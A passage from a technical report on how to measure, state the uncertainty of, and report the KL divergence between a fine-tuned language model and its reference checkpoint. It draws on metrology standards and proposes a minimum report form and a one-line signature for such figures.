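No formula converts a reverse KL into a forward KL. In the two-response case, the reverse KL was 0.368 nats and the forward KL was 0.511. If the policy's probabilities are instead 0.569 and 0.431 and the reference's are 0.9 and 0.1, the reverse KL is still 0.368 nats, but the forward KL is 0.266.

A change of reference has the same problem, though Gao and colleagues use an approximation for repeated rounds of human feedback. They assume that √KL adds up from round to round, because of how KL grew in their runs. For the earlier rounds that raised the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, adding the two roots and squaring the total gives 0.394 nats, close to the true 0.368. But if a third round returns the probability to 0.5, the rule gives 1.80 nats, while the true value is 0 because the policy is identical to the original. The rule is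 a reasonable guess only when every round pushes the model in the same direction.

Prompts and sampling settings cannot be changed by calculation either. This includes the question of who wrote the text. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, fine-tune models on demonstrations written by several teacher models. For each demonstrated token, they set a target distribution that gives the token at least a minimum probability and otherwise stays as close as possible in KL to the starting model. If the starting model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the minimum is 0.7, the divergence of the target from the starting model is

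0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) = 1.03 nats

The average of such values over a teacher's text describes the training targets, but estimating the reverse KL of the finished policy requires responses sampled from that policy.

Jing and colleagues also report that their method's policy drift is about one tenth of that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This ratio is the same in nats and bits, but it still depends on how drift is measured. One tenth in KL is just under one third in √KL, and the ratio could change if KL were computed in the other direction or on other text.

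### Reporting practice in nine papers

The two tables below apply the second, third and fourth checks to nine papers, which are a chosen sample and not a survey. The three papers from before 2025 are included as history because later work copied their methods or plots. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025), the only one of the nine not discussed earlier in this report, compares a new RL algorithm with PPO on summarization and dialogue.

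"Inferred" means a reader can work out the detail from other information in the paper. "Not given" means the paper omits the detail where it defines or reports KL, although an appendix or the released code may include it.

| Paper | Direction | Reference | Prompts | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 (Anthropic) | reverse | policy's initial snapshot | training prompts (inferred) | drawn during training; settings not given |
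| Gao and colleagues, 2022 (OpenAI) | reverse | supervised checkpoint | varied instructions; split not given | not given |
| Coste and colleagues, 2024 (Cambridge, UCL) | reverse | supervised checkpoint (inferred) | AlpacaFarm instructions; split not given | temperature 1; up to 256 tokens; top-p 1.0 for PPO training, 0.9 otherwise |
| Amini and colleagues, 2025 (ETH Zürich) | reverse | public GPT-2 model trained on film reviews | openings of 512 held-out reviews | 4,000 responses per prompt; temperature not given |
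| Brown and colleagues, 2025 (Cambridge) | reverse (inferred) | supervised checkpoint | held-out validation prompts | not given |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025 (MIT) | forward | model before fine-tuning | prompts from the new task | protocol in an appendix |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 (Mila and others) | reverse | initial model | mathematics training problems | temperature 1; up to 1,024 tokens |
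| Zhang and Ba, 2026 (Toronto) | formulas for both | moving average of the policy | training prompts (inferred) | policy's own responses; settings not given |
| Jing and colleagues, 2026 (HKUST) | target from starting model | starting model | training prompts in several domains | text written by teacher models |

| Paper | Unit | Averaging | Estimator | Uncertainty of the KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
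| Bai and colleagues | nats (inferred) | per response (inferred) | not given | not given |
| Gao and colleagues | nats | per response for best-of-n; not given for RL | formula for best-of-n; not given for RL | not given |
| Coste and colleagues | nats | per response for best-of-n; not given for PPO | formula for best-of-n; K2 for PPO | not given |
| Amini and colleagues | nats (inferred) | per response | five estimators, including K1 and full-vocabulary | standard deviation for each estimator |
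| Brown and colleagues | nats (inferred) | per response (inferred) | not given | not given |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | not given | per response (inferred) | described as approximate | noise mentioned, without a size |
| Shah and colleagues | nats (inferred) | summed over tokens | K1 or K3 | does not apply |
| Zhang and Ba | nats (inferred) | summed over tokens | exact for the top k tokens, sampled for the rest | does not apply |
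| Jing and colleagues | not given | per token | exact formula | does not apply |

The last three rows of each table describe divergences inside a training objective, so sampling uncertainty does not apply to them in the same way. The other six papers report how far a policy moved. Five use reverse KL, so the forward KL figures from Shenfeld and colleagues cannot be compared with theirs.

All six identify a reference, and most of the units can be worked out. The estimator and the uncertainty are reported less completely. For divergences measured from samples, only Amini et al. and Coste et al. give the formula alongside the figure, and only Amini et al. give a standard deviation. This is partly due to which papers were selected, since Amini et al. wrote about estimating KL and had more reason than the others to report these details.

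The plots by Brown and colleagues show why the uncertainty matters. They trained policies with different penalty coefficients and plotted each policy's final reward against its KL. The results were irregular enough that they suspected considerable noise in training, and they smoothed the curves. A value read off a smoothed curve blends neighboring runs and may not match any policy they trained. They used a modified copy of the TRL library, so a reader could identify the estimator from the code, but only with the same version.

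Comparisons within a paper are usually safer because the authors can hold everything else fixed. Amini and colleagues trained some policies with a K1 gradient and others with a full-vocabulary gradient, then plotted the KL of both groups using the full-vocabulary estimator. They saw the same overall trend when they measured with K1, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to come from the formula used to measure KL.

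The tables include no system cards or technical reports for commercial models released in 2025 or 2026, so they cannot show how often major developers publish a KL divergence in such documents. Published divergences would often be hard to interpret anyway, because many reports omit their sampling settings, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues.

### A worked comparison

Coste and colleagues modelled their experiments on those of Gao and colleagues, so the two sets of results seem ideal for comparison. Both use the same two optimization methods, proxy and gold reward models, and plots of reward against KL. Coste and colleagues say that most of their runs stayed below a KL of 150. A reader who finds a PPO policy at that value on each plot may ask whether the two policies moved equally far.

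Both figures are measured distances, so they pass the first check, and both use reverse KL. Gao and colleagues measure KL from the supervised checkpoint, and Coste and colleagues almost certainly do too. Coste and colleagues call their reference the "initial (pretrained) language model", which could mean the model before any fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations before PPO, and a caption describes the KL as the distance between the initial and current policy.

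Gao and colleagues started from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 checkpoint and Coste and colleagues from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint, and the two groups used different sets of instructions as prompts. The figures therefore fail the second check, and a reader cannot use them to say which policy is farther from a common starting point. A reader can still usefully ask the looser question of whether the two policies moved the same number of nats, each from its own reference on its own prompts.

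Both groups calculated KL for best-of-n from the same formula, so n = 12,500 appears at 8.4 nats on either plot. Two points at the same KL therefore have the same n, but the policies may have moved different distances from their initial policies, because the formula only gives an upper bound on KL.

For PPO, the estimator decides the matter. Gao and colleagues do not name theirs. Coste and colleagues used K2, half the squared log-ratio, but their formula does not specify whether the log-ratio belongs to a token or a whole response. The possible meanings of "150" are far apart:

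| How K2 was applied | What a value of 150 implies |
|---|---|
| to whole responses | a KL of at most 17.3 nats per response |
| to tokens, then summed | a KL of at most 277 nats per response |
| to tokens, then averaged | log-ratios of about 17 at a typical token |

The limit of 17.3 holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. K2 on whole responses is therefore at least KL²/2, so KL is at most √(2 × 150). When K2 is summed over tokens, the same reasoning gives a limit of √(2 × 256 × 150), or 277 nats, for responses of up to 256 tokens. The true value could be near 150, but that would be about 0.6 nats per token, and at that distance K2 gave less than half the true value in the earlier two-response case. The last reading is implausible because a log-ratio of 17 means that a token's probability changed by a factor of more than 20 million.

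If Gao and colleagues measured KL with an unbiased estimator and Coste and colleagues applied K2 to whole responses, a printed value of 150 would mean 150 nats in the Gao paper but at most 17.3 nats in the Coste paper. The shapes of the curves would not be comparable either. At large divergences, K2 on whole responses grows roughly as the square of KL, so its square root grows roughly in proportion to KL. A reward that rises in a straight line on the Gao plots would therefore flatten on the Coste plots, even if the two policies behaved identically.

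Readers therefore cannot compare the PPO figures as printed. Coste and colleagues have released their code, which could show how they applied K2. To recover the actual KL, readers would also need the log-ratios of individual responses, or the trained policies and their reference. The earlier experiment is harder to repeat because, as Coste and colleagues note, its gold reward model is closed-source.

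Most of Coste and colleagues' conclusions do not depend on the answer. Their main claim is that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization, and much of their evidence compares final gold rewards after the same number of PPO steps. A reader can check that comparison without using the KL axis.

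## Stating uncertainty and checking agreement between laboratories

Metrologists make results from different laboratories comparable by defining the quantity fully, stating an uncertainty and checking each laboratory's equipment against a shared reference. Published KL figures seldom come with an uncertainty, and laboratories seem to have no agreed pair of models on which to test their code.

### Definitions, references and agreement

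The main dictionary of metrology is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which is the International Organization of Legal Metrology's (OIML) edition of the JCGM vocabulary that defines "measurand". The definition of a measurand includes the conditions that affect its value, such as the temperature in the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. A laboratory that measures the rod at 23 °C gets a different length and has to correct for the metal's expansion. A KL figure also depends on conditions, such as the prompts and the sampling settings, but a laboratory cannot make a similar correction when these differ.

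Every definition of a measured quantity leaves some details open, and OIML calls the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty. No measurement of the quantity can have a smaller uncertainty than this. In the earlier example with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the average KL was 13.1 nats with cut-off responses and 10 nats without them. If a paper does not say whether it included cut-off responses, both values fit its definition. Treating the two as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of about 1.6 nats, which extra samples cannot reduce.

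A result is traceable if a documented chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding some uncertainty. For example, a shopkeeper checks a scale against test weights, an inspector checks those weights against better ones, and the chain ends at a national standard for the kilogram. For KL, the reference could be a reference pair of fixed, public models with an agreed divergence. OIML warns that a traceable result can still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for a given purpose.

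Results that trace back to the same reference are comparable, even if they describe different things, such as the distances to the Moon and from Paris to London. Compatibility is a stricter test for results meant to describe the same measurand. Two results are compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple, often two, of the standard uncertainty of their difference. Suppose two laboratories measure the same policy at 10.0 and 11.2 nats, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.5. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 nats. The gap of 1.2 is less than twice that, so the results are compatible. A gap of 2.0 would probably mean that a laboratory had made a mistake or understated its uncertainty, or that the two had measured different quantities.

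Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same people repeat a measurement with the same equipment and procedure over a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement when the laboratories, people and equipment differ. ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, gives the statistics for both. In its basic model, each result is the sum of an overall average, an offset particular to the laboratory, and a random error. In this invented example, five laboratories measure the same policy twice, with new responses each time:

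| Laboratory | First result (nats) | Second result (nats) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| B | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| C | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| D | 10.9 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| E | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |

The differences within each row give a repeatability standard deviation of 0.21 nats. The offsets between laboratories have a standard deviation of 0.61 nats, and combining the two gives a reproducibility standard deviation of 0.65 nats. A laboratory that estimated its uncertainty only by rerunning its own code would therefore understate it by a factor of three.

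Chemists look for such offsets with certified reference materials, samples whose certificates state the value of a property and its uncertainty. A laboratory measures the material as if it were an unknown sample and compares its result with the certificate. Some quantities get their scale from a reference material. For example, doctors express the concentration of the hormone lutropin in international units set by a World Health Organization standard.

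ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) is a draft fourth edition whose voting period ended in July 2026, but JCGM still lists the third edition on its publications page. The draft keeps the existing definition of measurement uncertainty as a number describing the spread of values that one could attribute to the measurand. One working group had proposed "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement" instead. According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), two thirds of about 450 people polled at a webinar favored the proposed wording, but half also wanted more justification for it. Because the existing definition requires a number, a general warning that a KL estimate is noisy does not count as a statement of uncertainty.

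### Does the measuring procedure define KL?

Some quantities are defined only by the procedure used to measure them. A Rockwell C hardness test presses a diamond cone into metal under a fixed load and converts the depth of the dent into a number, such as 43.5 HRC. A different cone or load gives a different number, and neither number is the metal's true hardness. OIML classes Rockwell hardness as an ordinal quantity, meaning that specimens can be ranked by it but differences and ratios between values have no physical meaning.

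The KL divergence between two fully specified distributions has a mathematical definition that does not depend on any estimator. Differences between KL values are also meaningful, because an increase from 10 to 12 nats adds as much to the average log-ratio as an increase from 2 to 4. Fixed prompts and decoding settings are part of the measurand's definition, just as a temperature of 20 °C is part of the definition of a rod's length.

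Hardness is a closer parallel for figures from a biased formula. A value of 150 from K2 on whole responses, for instance, is comparable only with other figures from the same formula. Hardness is also a good parallel for the loose idea of how far training has moved a model, which has no numerical value until someone chooses the prompts, and no choice of prompts is the natural one. KL on an agreed set of prompts would be a conventional index of movement, much as Rockwell C is for hardness.

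Software complicates the definition because "the policy" can mean the weights under exact arithmetic or the weights as one particular program runs them. The second meaning makes the program part of the measurand, which suits a developer who wants to know what users of one service receive. The first meaning is better for comparing laboratories, and the example below uses it, so rounding differences between programs count as measurement errors.

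### A worked uncertainty statement

The JCGM's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* sets out the usual method. A laboratory corrects for known errors, lists the remaining sources of uncertainty, expresses each as a standard deviation and combines them. Metrologists call this list an uncertainty budget, which is unrelated to a KL budget. Each standard deviation comes either from the statistics of repeated measurements (a Type A evaluation) or from other information, such as a calibration certificate or limits known from experience (a Type B evaluation).

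Suppose a laboratory measures the reverse KL of one checkpoint at 10.0 nats per response. All the figures are invented.

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (nats) | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sampling | Type A | 0.35 | 49% |
| Numerical mismatch | Type A | 0.20 | 16% |
| Length truncation | Type B | 0.30 | 36% |

The laboratory used one response to each of 108 prompts. If KL has a standard deviation of 3 nats between prompts and 2.05 nats between responses to the same prompt, as in the earlier sample-size example, the standard error is √((3² + 2.05²)/108) = 0.35 nats. To estimate the uncertainty from numerical mismatch, the laboratory scored the same responses with several programs and number formats. The resulting average KLs had a standard deviation of 0.20 nats.

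Truncation requires a correction as well as an uncertainty. The responses were cut off at 1,024 tokens, and their KL averaged 9.48 nats. From the KL per token near the cut-off and a guess at the missing length, the laboratory judged that completing the responses would add between 0 and 1.04 nats. It added the midpoint, 0.52, giving 10.0 nats. If every value in that range is equally plausible, the standard uncertainty of the correction is half the range's width divided by √3, or 0.30 nats.

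The combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(0.35² + 0.20² + 0.30²) = 0.50 nats

Multiplying the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor gives the expanded uncertainty. A factor of 2 gives an interval that covers the true value about 95 percent of the time if the errors are roughly normal. A laboratory with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 nats would then report "10.0 ± 1.0 nats per response, coverage factor 2". If the report left out the coverage factor, a reader could mistake the 1.0 for a standard uncertainty and think the measurement was half as precise as it is.

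On a plot of √KL, a result of 10 nats with a standard uncertainty of 0.50 nats has a central value of 3.16. Its standard uncertainty is the uncertainty of KL divided by 2√KL, which is 0.50/(2 × 3.16) = 0.08. This rule treats the square-root curve as a straight line near the measured value, which works well at 10 nats but fails near zero. For a result of 0.5 ± 1.0 nats, part of the interval is negative and has no real square root. In 2026, JCGM amended the Guide's treatment of nonlinear formulas after one of its working groups found an inconsistency in it.

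Adding the squares assumes that the three errors are independent, but they may not be here. If the sample contains too many prompts that call for long answers, both the average KL and the amount of missing text will probably be too high. With a correlation of 0.5 between the prompt and truncation errors, the combined uncertainty rises to 0.60. If all three errors had a correlation of 1 with each other, the combined uncertainty would be their sum, 0.85, and the reported result would be 10.0 ± 1.7.

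The uncertainty budget also shows where more work would help. Using four times as many prompts would reduce the total from 0.50 to 0.40, whereas halving the numerical mismatch would reduce it only to 0.47. The laboratory could also redefine the measurand as the KL of responses limited to 1,024 tokens. It would then need no truncation correction, and the result would be 9.5 ± 0.8 nats, which is more precise but excludes any divergence beyond that limit.

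### One checkpoint or a training method

The ±1.0 is the uncertainty for one fixed set of weights. It does not include variation between training runs with the same settings, and Ziegler and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed could end at quite different divergences.

Suppose the developer trains five times with different seeds and measures final divergences of 8.1, 9.2, 10.0, 10.9 and 11.8 nats. The mean is 10.0 and the standard deviation between runs is 1.4, almost three times the standard uncertainty of a single measurement. Using more prompts would make each figure more precise but would not bring the runs closer together. The developer should report the measurement uncertainty and the spread between runs separately, for instance "released checkpoint: 10.0 ± 1.0 nats, coverage factor 2; five training runs: mean 10.0, standard deviation 1.4". The mean for the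 method has a standard error of 0.64 from the choice of seeds, plus any error common to all five measurements, such as an unrepresentative set of prompts.

If a paper measures one checkpoint from method A at 10.0 ± 1.0 nats and one from method B at 13.0 ± 1.0, that is good evidence that the checkpoints differ, but much weaker evidence that the methods do. If both methods have a standard deviation of 1.4 nats between runs, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.0, so a gap of 3.0 could easily be due to the seeds.

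### Fixed prompts or a wider population

An author also has to decide whether the figure describes only the prompts tested or the larger set they came from. The same choice arises for benchmark scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty because the test contains only a sample of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

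For the 10-nat checkpoint, prompt sampling contributes 0.35 nats to the uncertainty if the 108 prompts represent a larger population. If the quantity being measured concerns only these prompts, only variation between responses contributes, adding 2.05/√108 = 0.20 nats. The combined uncertainty then falls to 0.41 nats, and the reported value is 10.0 ± 0.8 nats.

The choice also affects comparisons between laboratories. Two laboratories that use the same 108 prompts share any error from an unrepresentative selection, which cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. The standard uncertainty of the difference falls from 0.71 to 0.58 nats. Results of 10.0 and 11.2 nats then fail the compatibility test, because their difference of 1.2 nats is more than twice 0.58.

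Keller and colleagues also propose generalized linear mixed models, which estimate separately how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when a model answers the same question again. The language models they tested averaged about 83 percent on two sets of reasoning questions, but on one set their results varied less when they repeated a question and more from question to question. An author measuring KL could use the same approach to decide whether to add prompts or responses, but only if at least some prompts have more than one response. The method narrows the uncertainty by making extra assumptions about the data, and NIST wants evaluators to disclose those assumptions. For KL, the author would need a statistical model suited to continuous and often skewed log-ratios instead of right-or-wrong answers.

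Other official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NIST's report on ARIA, a separate pilot evaluation, lists methods for capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty as still in development. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers how to design, run and debug automatically graded tests. This guidance is about how well models perform, so it did not need to cover direction, reference checkpoints or the other choices specific to KL.

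### A comparison exercise

An exercise for KL could begin with models simple enough to have an exact answer. Shah and colleagues used such a pair to study errors in gradients. Each model writes a fixed number of binary digits. The probability that the next digit is 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·c))

where c is the number of 1s so far, and a and b are parameters that differ between the two models. Because the next digit depends only on c, a program can track the probability of each value of c instead of listing every sequence. It multiplies each probability by the next-digit divergence at that value and adds up the results, as in the chain rule. For 100 digits, this means 5,050 combinations of position and count instead of 2¹⁰⁰ sequences.

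Take three digits, a reference with a and b both 0, and a policy with a = 0 and b = 3. The reference writes each digit with probability 0.5. The policy does the same until it has written a 1, after which it writes another 1 with probability 0.953, rising to 0.998 after two. The exact reverse KL is 0.711 nats per response, and common mistakes give recognizably different values:

| Submitted value | Likely cause |
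|---|---|
| 0.711 | correct |
| 1.025 | bits instead of nats |
| 0.237 | division by the number of tokens |
| 1.433 | forward KL |
| 1.762 | models swapped in the token formula, with text still from the policy |
| 0.671 | text from the reference instead of the policy |
| 0.564 | K2 applied to whole responses |
| 0.385 | K2 summed over tokens |
| 0.251 | last token missing |

With 10,000 sampled sequences, K1 has a standard error of 0.008 nats here, small enough to distinguish 0.671 from 0.711. Using several parameter settings would guard against two different mistakes happening to give the same value. Laboratories can use this task to check their own code, but it would not work as an examination because participants could calculate the right answer from the parameters.

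The exercise should then move to a public pair of real checkpoints, with permanent version numbers and a fixed list of prompts. Giving the laboratories a little more freedom at each stage helps locate the cause of any disagreement.

| Task | What the organizer fixes | What disagreement would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | the binary models | mistakes in direction, unit, averaging or estimator |
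| Shared responses | checkpoints, prompts, template and a file of responses as token numbers | different number formats or scoring programs, a misapplied template, a missing end-of-response token |
| Fresh responses | checkpoints, prompts, template and sampling settings | hidden truncation, stale text, understated sampling error |
| Free choice | only the two checkpoints | definitional uncertainty in the phrase "KL divergence from the starting model" |

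If the reproducibility standard deviation is 0.1 nats for shared responses and 0.65 nats for fresh ones, most of the disagreement comes from generating the text. If the standard deviation is 5 nats in the free-choice task, better estimators would do little to make published figures comparable, because the laboratories are measuring different things.

Laboratories should submit their results before they see the agreed value or one another's figures. Otherwise, a laboratory with an unusual result might look for errors only until it matched the rest. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a related program that evaluates models on blind datasets. That program hides the test data, whereas a KL exercise would publish the prompts and hide only the results.

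The organizer could also include two hidden checks. The first is a policy identical to its reference. Its true divergence is zero, so a laboratory that reports 4 nats has probably scored the two models with different programs. The second tests repeatability by including the same pair of checkpoints under two names. Since participants could spot identical files, the organizer could reorder the internal units of one copy, which changes the file but not the function it computes, apart from rounding.

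The KL divergence between two real checkpoints cannot be computed exactly, so someone must establish an agreed value. The organizer could run the full-vocabulary estimator in 32-bit arithmetic on a very large sample, with two independently written programs. Averaging the participants' results is less work but riskier, because laboratories that use the same library can all make the same mistake.

### Where the analogy with physical measurement fails

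Every laboratory can keep an exact copy of a checkpoint, whereas a chemical reference material can spoil, run out or vary from bottle to bottle. This makes a reference pair easy to distribute, but it also makes it easier for laboratories to agree without showing that their results are accurate. Two laboratories running the same code on the same hardware with the same random seed may get identical results, including identical errors. Agreement is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if the laboratories used different code.

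A reference pair may also behave differently from the models that laboratories need to measure. Metrologists call a related property commutability, which ISO lists in the draft vocabulary. A reference material is commutable if the results of different measuring procedures relate to each other in the same way for that material as for ordinary samples. The binary models cannot test tokenizers, templates or rounding in large networks. A small conventional model would not reveal the routing differences that affect mixture-of-experts models, so the exercise would need several pairs, which would have to be replaced as architectures change.

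The usual uncertainty statement can fail for KL in ways that are rare for measurements of length or mass. If the sample misses rare responses with large log-ratios, an interval with a coverage factor of 2 can contain the true value less than 95 percent of the time. If truncation has made the reverse KL infinite, no finite "±" value can describe the error.

Limited access to models also restricts the method. A chemist can send half of a sample to another laboratory, but a developer with a closed model will rarely share its weights, let alone those of the earlier checkpoint that served as the reference. Without the weights, other laboratories can check the developer's measuring code on a public pair of models, but they cannot repeat the measurement behind the published figure.

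## What a reporting standard would require

Machine-learning research has general rules on reproducibility but does not seem to have a standard for reporting how far fine-tuning has moved a model. The NeurIPS conference asks authors for a reasonable way to reproduce their results, such as code, detailed instructions or a model checkpoint, according to guidelines reprinted in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026). An author could follow that advice and still report a KL figure without its direction or unit. The report form and signature below are therefore a proposal, and they borrow from machine translation and differential privacy, two fields that have had similar trouble comparing published numbers.

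### SacreBLEU

BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a human translation. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, showed that "BLEU" refers to many slightly different calculations. One system's English–Finnish output scored 22.04 against one human translation and 25.25 against two. Different ways of splitting the text into words changed scores by about 1 point on average and by up to 1.8, which is more than the improvement many papers reported. Post tried to work out which calculation seven influential papers had used, but could not for four of them.

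Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that downloads the test set, splits the text into words itself and prints a signature that authors can publish with the score. The signature consists of short codes joined by plus signs, such as `t.wmt14` for the test set and `tok.13a` for the word-splitting rule. Other codes record the treatment of capital letters, the language pair, the number of human translations, the smoothing method and the software version.

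Post's example was evalb, a program for scoring automatic grammatical analysis. It comes with a file that settles borderline questions, such as whether punctuation counts, and researchers had used it to compare scores across papers for almost thirty years.

Researchers adopted SacreBLEU slowly. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. In the last two years of that period, nearly 40 percent of papers compared their scores with scores copied from other papers, yet SacreBLEU was still far from standard practice. Authors who used it often left out the signature, and some compared its scores with those of other tools. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores, which suggests that its use has grown, although one paper's description is weaker evidence than a count of papers.

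### Publishing ε

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to published results. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Therefore ε is an upper bound on the kind of log-ratio that KL divergence averages, and practitioners also speak of a privacy budget.

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed practitioners for *Differential Privacy in Practice* and found no clear consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public registry where organizations would disclose the ε values they use. They also warned that ε alone is not enough. A film service that protects each viewing separately gives much weaker protection than one that protects a person's whole viewing history, even if both report the same ε.

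NIST's draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) explains that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if they protect different units or have different values of δ, a second parameter that allows for rare failures. The same guarantee can appear as ε = 1.45 or ε = 4.39, depending on which δ the author picks when converting it from another form. The draft therefore tells authors to publish the original parameters so that readers can redo the conversion. When NIST released the final guide in March 2025, it said that a lack of standards can still make differential privacy hard to use well.

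The registry opened in 2025, six years after the proposal. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a prototype with 21 deployments and a study of 16 practitioners who tried it. The practitioners had a higher opinion of deployments that disclosed more, which gives organizations a reason to take part. But the practitioners also worried about the effort of adding entries, attracting regulators' attention, and popular but poor choices becoming the norm.

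### The minimum report

A minimum KL report needs eight items. The entries below describe an invented policy, Helper-7B.

| Item | Example entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | reverse KL per response, KL(π ‖ ρ): 12.0 nats | mistaking a forward, per-token or base-2 figure for this one |
| Models | π: Helper-7B after RL, checksum 3f2a; ρ: its supervised checkpoint, checksum 91bc | measuring from a different stage of training |
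| Prompts | HelpSet 2, test split, 500 prompts, chat template 4d7e | attributing a difference between prompts to the models |
| Decoding | temperature 1, no truncation; limit of 4,096 tokens, which no response reached | mixing two distributions, or losing the ends of long responses |
| Mean length | 240 tokens | confusing longer responses with larger changes per token |
| Estimator | full-vocabulary, with both models scored by ScoreKit 1.3 in 32-bit arithmetic; K1 gives 12.1 | hidden bias, or software differences that look like training |
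| Sample size | 4 responses to each prompt, 2,000 in all | treating repeated responses as if they were new prompts |
| Uncertainty | ±0.5 nats, coverage factor 2, for all prompts of this kind | treating noise as a real difference |

The checksums are short codes computed from the files, so anyone with a file can confirm that it is the right one. The uncertainty estimate assumes that KL has a standard deviation of 4 nats between prompts and 3 nats between responses to the same prompt. Sampling then contributes √(4²/500 + 3²/2000) = 0.19 nats. Adding 0.15 nats for numerical mismatch in quadrature gives 0.24 nats, and doubling that gives about 0.5 nats.

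A paper has to state each choice explicitly because conventions differ and change over time. Kwa and colleagues define the KL between two policies as an average over the situations that a policy reaches, which for a chatbot is closer to a per-token figure than a per-response one. Shah and colleagues note that early work on human feedback used K1, a 2024 paper proposed K3, and a 2025 paper proposed the full-vocabulary estimator, so a reader can't safely guess which estimator a paper used.

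The mean response length is easy to overlook. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* adopts a main KL budget of about 0.3 per token because helpfulness dropped in all its models around that value. This budget would be 30 nats per response for 100-token responses and 300 for 1,000-token responses.

The form includes a measured distance but leaves the penalty coefficient, β, for the fuller report because β is 0 in some runs, such as the main ones in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026).

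The standard should also settle borderline questions in advance, as evalb did. Reasonable defaults are to count the end-of-response token and hidden reasoning, exclude text returned by tools, and keep responses that hit the length limit in the average. Authors would then need to mention only departures from these defaults. For best-of-n, the estimator entry would contain n and the words "formula, upper bound".

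### The fuller report

| Item | Example entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 17.4 ± 0.9 nats, from 2,000 responses by the reference | overlooking responses that the policy has almost stopped giving |
| Distribution over prompts | averages for single prompts: 10th percentile 7.0 nats, median 11.6, 90th percentile 17.6 | missing a large change on a few kinds of prompt |
| Other measures of optimization | proxy reward up 1.9 standard deviations; 71 percent win rate with an independent judge; 1,000 GRPO steps of 512 responses; K3 in the loss, β = 0.02 | assuming that equal KL means equal optimization |
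| Code and stored log-probabilities | a fixed version of the code, and a file covering every response | being unable to recalculate the figure under another convention |

Authors may object to the extra computation. Helper-7B generated 512,000 responses during training, and the fuller report needs 4,000 more, which is under 1 percent. The proportion is larger for small experiments. The main runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* took 300 steps with 32 responses each, or 9,600 in all, so 2,000 more responses would add about a fifth. Sampling only one response to each of 500 prompts would add about 5 percent. For Helper-7B, sampling one response per prompt would raise the sampling error only from 0.19 to 0.22 nats, because the extra responses to each prompt mainly help to describe the spread between prompts.

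The file would take up about 8 megabytes. For each of the 480,000 tokens that Helper-7B wrote, it would hold four four-byte values: the token's number, its log-probability under each of the two models, and the next-token divergence at that position. A reader could use it to recalculate the figure with K1 or K3, or to average it over tokens instead of responses.

For very long agent transcripts, a report would also need to show when the divergence occurs, because an average can hide this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes agents with a KL budget for a whole episode. With 20 nats, an agent could use enough of the budget at the start to settle into saying nothing, a simple policy that was unlikely under the original model. With 10 nats, an agent used almost the entire budget trying to make the same switch and only partly succeeded.

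For agents with long episodes, authors should report the running total of KL at fixed token counts. For example, an agent that writes 50,000 tokens per episode might have a KL of 20 nats after 1,000 tokens, 35 after 10,000 and 60 at the end. By the chain rule, each running total is the exact divergence between the distributions of transcripts cut off at that point. A laboratory that stops its agents at 10,000 tokens can compare its result with the 35-nat figure, provided that the models, tasks and tools match. The prompts entry should name the versions of the tools and the simulated environment.

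### A one-line signature

The settings of the Helper-7B measurement fit on one line:

`KL+d.rev+u.nat+a.seq+ref.91bc+p.e07d+tpl.4d7e+T.1+cut.none+max.4096 / e.full+n.500x4+fp.32+sw.1.3 / v.0.1`

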